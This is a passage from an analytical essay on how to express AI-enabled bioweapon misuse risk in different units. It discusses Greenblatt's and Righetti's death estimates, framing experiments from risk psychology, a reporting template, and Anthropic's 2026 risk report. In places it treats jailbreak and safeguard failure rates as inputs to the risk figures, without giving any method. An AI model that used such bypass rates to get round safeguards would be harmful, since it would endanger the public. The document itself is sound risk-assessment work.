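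For a yearly probability, the mean is the right figure. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true rate is 0.1% a year and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the chance of an attack next year is about 1.1%, because the higher rate may be the true one.

The same is true of expected deaths and anything calculated from them. With the rough means from the section on yearly figures, AI would add about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000, and Righetti's $100 billion would become about $440 billion.

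A central estimate much closer to the bottom of its range than to the top is probably a median. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths a year, in a range from 1,200 to 305,000, is a clear example. Anyone comparing it with a limit on expected deaths should ask for the mean of the simulations, which takes no extra work to calculate.

A regulator who finds the mean too unstable could set the limit on a percentile instead, for example by requiring at least 95% confidence that the yearly chance is below 2%. Righetti's estimate would exceed that limit, because its 95th percentile is 12.75%.

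### An estimate that combines several units

Some estimates don't fit neatly into any row of the table. In the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that releasing such models with open weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation.

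The figure covers one year and a whole class of models. It is measured against a baseline in which nobody releases the weights of such models and the closed ones have high-quality safeguards. Multiplying the figure by ten for ten releases would therefore be wrong, as would attributing all of it to the next company that releases such a model. Once the first is available to everybody, a second may add very little risk.

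Greenblatt's inputs are about 30 million deaths from COVID-19 and an increase of "somewhat more than 0.1% per year" in the chance of a similar pandemic. At exactly 0.1%, these give 30,000 expected deaths a year, less than a third of the total estimate. The rest has to come from a higher probability or worse outcomes. Greenblatt stresses that the harm is heavy-tailed, partly because pandemics vary greatly in size and partly because one attack might inspire others. The estimate is a rough judgement, and Greenblatt calls it quite uncertain.

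It can still go through the procedure. Spread over the world's population, 100,000 deaths a year are a yearly risk of about 1 in 80,000 per person, which HSE would place between broadly acceptable and unacceptable. HSE's societal limit was written for accidents that kill 50 people. An added 0.1% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million is five times the chance that limit allows.

Greenblatt also converts the deaths into $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, at $1 million to $10 million per life. The lower figure matches Righetti's $100 billion, but it represents 100,000 deaths rather than 12,000. Dollar losses are therefore comparable only if they use the same value per life. Greenblatt then asks whether open weights would add 0.1% to 1% to GDP, compared with releasing the same models without open weights. This gain can be compared with the losses because both are yearly amounts and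 both measure the effect of opening the weights.

In a reply to the post, a reader calculates that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population per year from 1900 to 2023. For the 2025 population, that would be 2.36 million deaths a year, so the 100,000 deaths in Greenblatt's estimate would be an increase of 4.24%. The reader doesn't claim to know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

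The calculation is correct and the periods match, but its baseline includes every natural epidemic, including the influenza of 1918. The same 100,000 deaths would be 50 times Righetti's baseline of 2,000 deaths a year from deliberate epidemics started by individuals and small groups. The first comparison is useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing pandemics in general, while the second shows how much open weights might change the threat from terrorists. Neither ratio can be compared directly with a limit on the number of deaths.

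The reader also asked whether anyone had modelled these deaths, and Greenblatt replied that more formal estimates based on expert surveys existed but weren't yet public. Righetti's report came out later that year. Greenblatt's figure is about eight times Righetti's median of 12,000 added deaths but only twice the rough mean of 50,000, so much of the disagreement may come from comparing a mean with a median. Greenblatt and Righetti also define the AI's capabilities differently, so any closer comparison is doubtful.

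In the same post, Greenblatt argues that open weights probably do more good than harm at this level of capability, because they help outside researchers reduce the risk of humans losing control of AI. That conclusion depends on a separate estimate of much larger risks, which a tolerance for misuse alone would leave out.

Later in 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Greenblatt's *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model* puts the expected deaths from that release at perhaps 2,000 "in absolute terms counterfactually". "Absolute" seems to mean a number of deaths rather than a percentage. The figure is a marginal risk, and Greenblatt says it would be higher if OpenAI were the only developer or if other developers were always at least as careful.

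The figure for this release is one-fiftieth of the 100,000 deaths a year in the earlier post, but that ratio mixes differences in capability, competition and possibly time. The new figure has no period, and its baseline includes other companies' open models, which the earlier baseline excluded. Greenblatt also thought there was only about a 25% chance that the model met OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and one commenter considered it so much less capable than its test scores suggested that it posed almost no risk. The two figures alone don't show how much each difference contributes, or that this release was 50 times safer.

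## Choosing which units to publish

A developer who has worked out the risk in every unit must still choose which figures to put in the summary that most people read. The choice matters because people react differently to the same risk when it is stated in different units. Psychologists noticed this in the 1970s when they studied why so few drivers wore seat belts.

### Seat belts: one trip or a lifetime

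*Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1978) estimated that about 1 in 3.5 million car trips in the US ended in a fatal accident and about 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Americans took about 800 trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the repeated-tries formula gives about a 1% lifetime chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury. The per-trip figures describe the same risk, but they make a seat belt seem hardly worth the trouble.

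The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, and randomly gave them either the risks per trip or the risks over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the per-trip group, 10% expected the information to change how often they wore a seat belt. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear one more often. Support for a law requiring seat belts or air bags was 54% in the per-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

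The unit alone can't explain the difference between the groups, because each group also read an argument that fit its unit. The per-trip group read that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". The experiment also measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they did.

A larger follow-up was less encouraging. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, assigned 285 people to eight groups. Five groups saw or heard messages warning that one driver in three would suffer a serious injury over a lifetime of driving. Afterwards, 31% of people who got both the television and radio versions reported wearing belts more often, compared with 6% of those who got no message. But 14% of people who watched a film about drunk driving that mentioned neither belts nor lifetime risk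 also reported wearing belts more often, the same share as for one of the radio versions.

Observed belt use rose sharply during the study, but Schwalm and Slovic couldn't attribute the rise to any message. So there is some evidence that giving a risk for a longer period changes people's stated opinions of it, but much less evidence that it changes their behavior. Stated opinions still matter for AI because regulators can base rules on their opinions of a risk.

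Slovic and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each policy cost $500 and covered the same expected loss. Only 33% insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have meant losing the farm, while 73% insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980. Readers who see only a small yearly probability may similarly give too little weight to the number of deaths involved.

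### Coal: deaths per ton or per miner

A risk can also be rising when measured in one unit and falling when measured in another. Crouch and Wilson's 1982 book *Risk/Benefit Analysis* gives the example of accidental deaths in US coal mines, which Slovic later used too. The rates below come from Laird, in *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, and the total deaths come from MSHA's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, the official US count.

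| Measure | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million tons of coal | 1.15 | 0.42 | Down 63% |
| Deaths per 1,000 miners | 1.33 | 1.81 | Up 36% |
| Total deaths | 643 | 260 | Down 60% |

New machinery let the mines produce slightly more coal with less than a third of the workers. Fewer miners died, but those who kept their jobs were in more danger than before.

Someone could also hide a real rise by choosing the years carefully. By MSHA's figures, the rate per 1,000 miners was already 1.78 in 1951, so a comparison that started one year later would show almost no rise. The rate fell to 1.27 in 1971, so a comparison that ended one year later would show a small improvement. But the rise was real, since the rate was below 1.4 in four of the first five years of the 1950s and stayed above 1.5 throughout the 1960s.

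Crouch and Wilson advise analysts to present both deaths per ton and deaths per worker and let the decision-maker choose. Laird replies that nothing in the methods of risk assessment ensures that an analyst will think of both. Crouch and Wilson also describe deaths per ton as the more appropriate measure "from a national point of view" and deaths per worker as a labour leader's concern. Laird objects that this treats the question of who bears the risk as a special interest.

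Dividing by AI traffic can mislead in the same way as dividing by tons of coal, because a developer could accurately report a falling failure rate while the danger grew. Suppose the invented model's traffic doubled while the number of determined attackers grew from 20 to 30 a year. The failure rate over all traffic would fall from 5.5 to 4.1 in 100 billion, but expected extra deaths would rise from 1,140 to about 1,700 a year.

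### Small denominators and time frames

Later experiments tested whether people adjust for a change of unit when the conversion is easy. Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, asked 48 students to rate 11 causes of death on a scale from 0 to 25. Each student saw deaths per day in one session and deaths per year in another, a week apart. A hundred cancer deaths a day equals 36,500 a year, but the yearly figures got higher average ratings for all 11 causes. The difference was small (an average of 14.5 for yearly figures and 13.2 for daily ones), and 18 of the 48 students rated the daily figures higher.

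Bonner and Newell attribute this to ratio bias, the tendency to pay more attention to the number of deaths than to the group or period they are counted against. They cite a 1997 experiment by Yamagishi in which a cancer death rate of 1,286 in 10,000 struck people as more dangerous than one of 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

Bonner and Newell's result conflicts with that of Chandran and Menon (2004), who found that a health risk seemed greater when people read that it struck "every day" instead of "every year". But Bonner and Newell had changed the test. Chandran and Menon told readers that "a significant number of people" were affected, without giving a number, so readers may have inferred a far larger total from "every day" than from "every year".

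Other research compares ways of writing the same probability. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave online participants £1 and asked them to choose between a certain loss of 5 pence and a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer people gambled when the chance was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". The difference persisted when the certain loss was 6 pence but disappeared at 7 pence.

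The size of this effect is in dispute. Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) argue in *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* that it is smaller than people think. But *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* reports that "1 in x" raised the perceived risk by 30 points compared with a percentage, while "x in 100" raised it by 11. The gap may shrink for risks of around 0.1%, the smallest in that experiment.

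The two effects have opposite results. Ratio bias should make "5 in 100" look worse than "1 in 20", but Pighin and colleagues found the opposite. They note that researchers don't yet know when each effect is stronger. None of these experiments used a risk as small as 5.5 in 100 billion, so nobody knows which format would be neutral for AI risks. The safest practice is to write both sides of any comparison in the same format with the same denominator.

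### Who gains from the choice

Whoever picks the unit can make a risk look small without stating anything false. The developer usually publishes first and has a commercial reason to look safe. Critics have their own reasons to choose alarming units. Slovic and colleagues openly preferred the lifetime figure for crash risk because it might get more people to wear seat belts.

A persuasive unit does less harm if readers can convert it to other units. A driver who knows the risk per trip needs only the number of trips to work out the lifetime risk. A reader who knows a model's failure rate per query needs every other factor in the risk calculation to convert it, and has to guess those factors if the developer doesn't publish its estimates.

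Developers can reasonably reply that they publish rates per query because they can measure them, and another laboratory can repeat the test and dispute the result. An annual figure depends on judgements about people nobody has counted, and experts such as Righetti's reviewers differ widely in those judgements. Journalists would probably repeat "1.1% a year" without the assumptions behind it. Some of the inputs might also be useful to attackers, and Anthropic redacted a whole appendix of its February 2026 risk report.

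These are good reasons to publish the measured rate in full and to give the annual figure as a range, but weaker reasons to leave the annual figure out, because developers draw conclusions about overall risk anyway. Anthropic's February report concludes that the risk from each of its priority threats is low and that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Nobody could reach that conclusion from a failure rate alone, so someone must have judged, at least roughly, how many people might attempt an attack and how much harm they could do. Publishing those judgements would let others challenge them.

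### Which unit suits which reader

Safeguard engineers need per-query figures. With these, they can change a classifier, rerun the same tests and see the effect within hours. An annual figure would be too uncertain to show whether the change helped.

Red teams and threat analysts need figures per attacker because they study how people persist, share bypasses and get around bans. Each figure should come with the attacker's assumed skill, the time or number of tries allowed, and the number of answers that count as help.

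The people who approve a launch need both the added and the absolute risk per release, along with the planned length of the release.

Regulators and the public need the risk per year because they can compare it with other dangers and with existing limits. The yearly probability should appear next to the deaths per event, for the reason the farm experiment suggests.

Giving each group only its own figure would cause a different problem. Slovic and colleagues describe how safety officials, who think about millions of trips, and motorists, who think about one, frustrate each other even though both are partly right. A safeguards team that has just halved its failure rate could have the same argument with a regulator who sees no change in the annual risk. Publishing all the figures on one page, with the inputs that connect them, could make the argument easier to settle.

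### A reporting template

The template below fits on one page. In the template, "measured" means the developer counted something in tests or logs, and "judged" means somebody estimated it. A calculated figure is only as reliable as the judgements that go into it.

| Entry | Invented example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Event, severity and people at risk | An attack that kills 100,000 people, who could be anywhere | Judged |
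| Exposure and period | One model, all users, 18 months | Planned |
| Disguised harmful queries answered | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| Determined attackers | 20 a year, with 1,000 disguised harmful queries each | Judged |
| Answers needed for real help | One | Judged |
| Attackers who get help | 63%, if tries are independent | Calculated |
| An attacker's chance of success | 0.01% without help, 0.1% with it | Judged |
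| Baseline without the model | 0.2% chance of an attack per year | Calculated |
| Added risk per release | 1.7% chance of an attack | Calculated |
| Added risk per year | 1.1% chance of an attack; 1,140 expected deaths | Calculated |
| Added risk per year if attackers need five answers | About 1 in 15,000; 7 expected deaths | Calculated |

Only one entry is measured, and a real report should add how many attempts the testers made and who designed them. The last row shows the result under a different answer to the most important open question. Readers who disagree with another judgement can substitute their own. For example, assuming 40 attackers a year would double the added risk to about 2.3%.

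Developers should fix their units during planning, along with their risk criteria and baseline, so that they can't switch to more flattering ones later.

### The template and a real risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 report is a good test of the template because it assesses both safeguards and model capabilities. The table covers its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons. The entry on answers needed comes from the detailed assessment, and the rest comes mainly from the report's executive summary.

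| Entry | What Anthropic provides | Could an outsider fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Individuals or small groups use AI to gain access to known weapons | Yes |
| Severity | "Catastrophic harm" | Not as a number of deaths |
| Exposure | All of Anthropic's models, including internal ones | Yes, for the company but not for one release |
| Period | None stated for the rating | No |
| Disguised harmful queries answered | A description of the testing; rates appear in separate papers | Partly |
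| Answers needed | Help with "dozens of queries" | Roughly |
| Attackers per year and uplift | No figures in the summary | No |
| Baseline | Other developers' systems, for marginal risk | In words |
| Overall risk | "Very low but not negligible" | In words |

An outsider could therefore describe the threat and partly assess how well the safeguards work, but couldn't calculate a risk per release or per year. Anthropic also gives a numerical estimate of how often a public universal jailbreak would be available, but this describes gaps in the safeguards rather than the chance of harm.

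The verbal ratings are hard to compare even with each other. The same summary rates novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and describes potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. If the rating includes severity, "low" must mean a much smaller probability than it would for a less deadly weapon. If it describes probability alone, a risk rated "low" could still involve a very large number of expected deaths.

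Changes in the ratings are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic raised its February rating from "very low" to "low" because of the contractor gap, outsiders couldn't tell whether its estimate had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

Anthropic would need outside help with some entries, such as the number of attackers. But it could state the period its ratings cover and the number of deaths it has in mind without new research.
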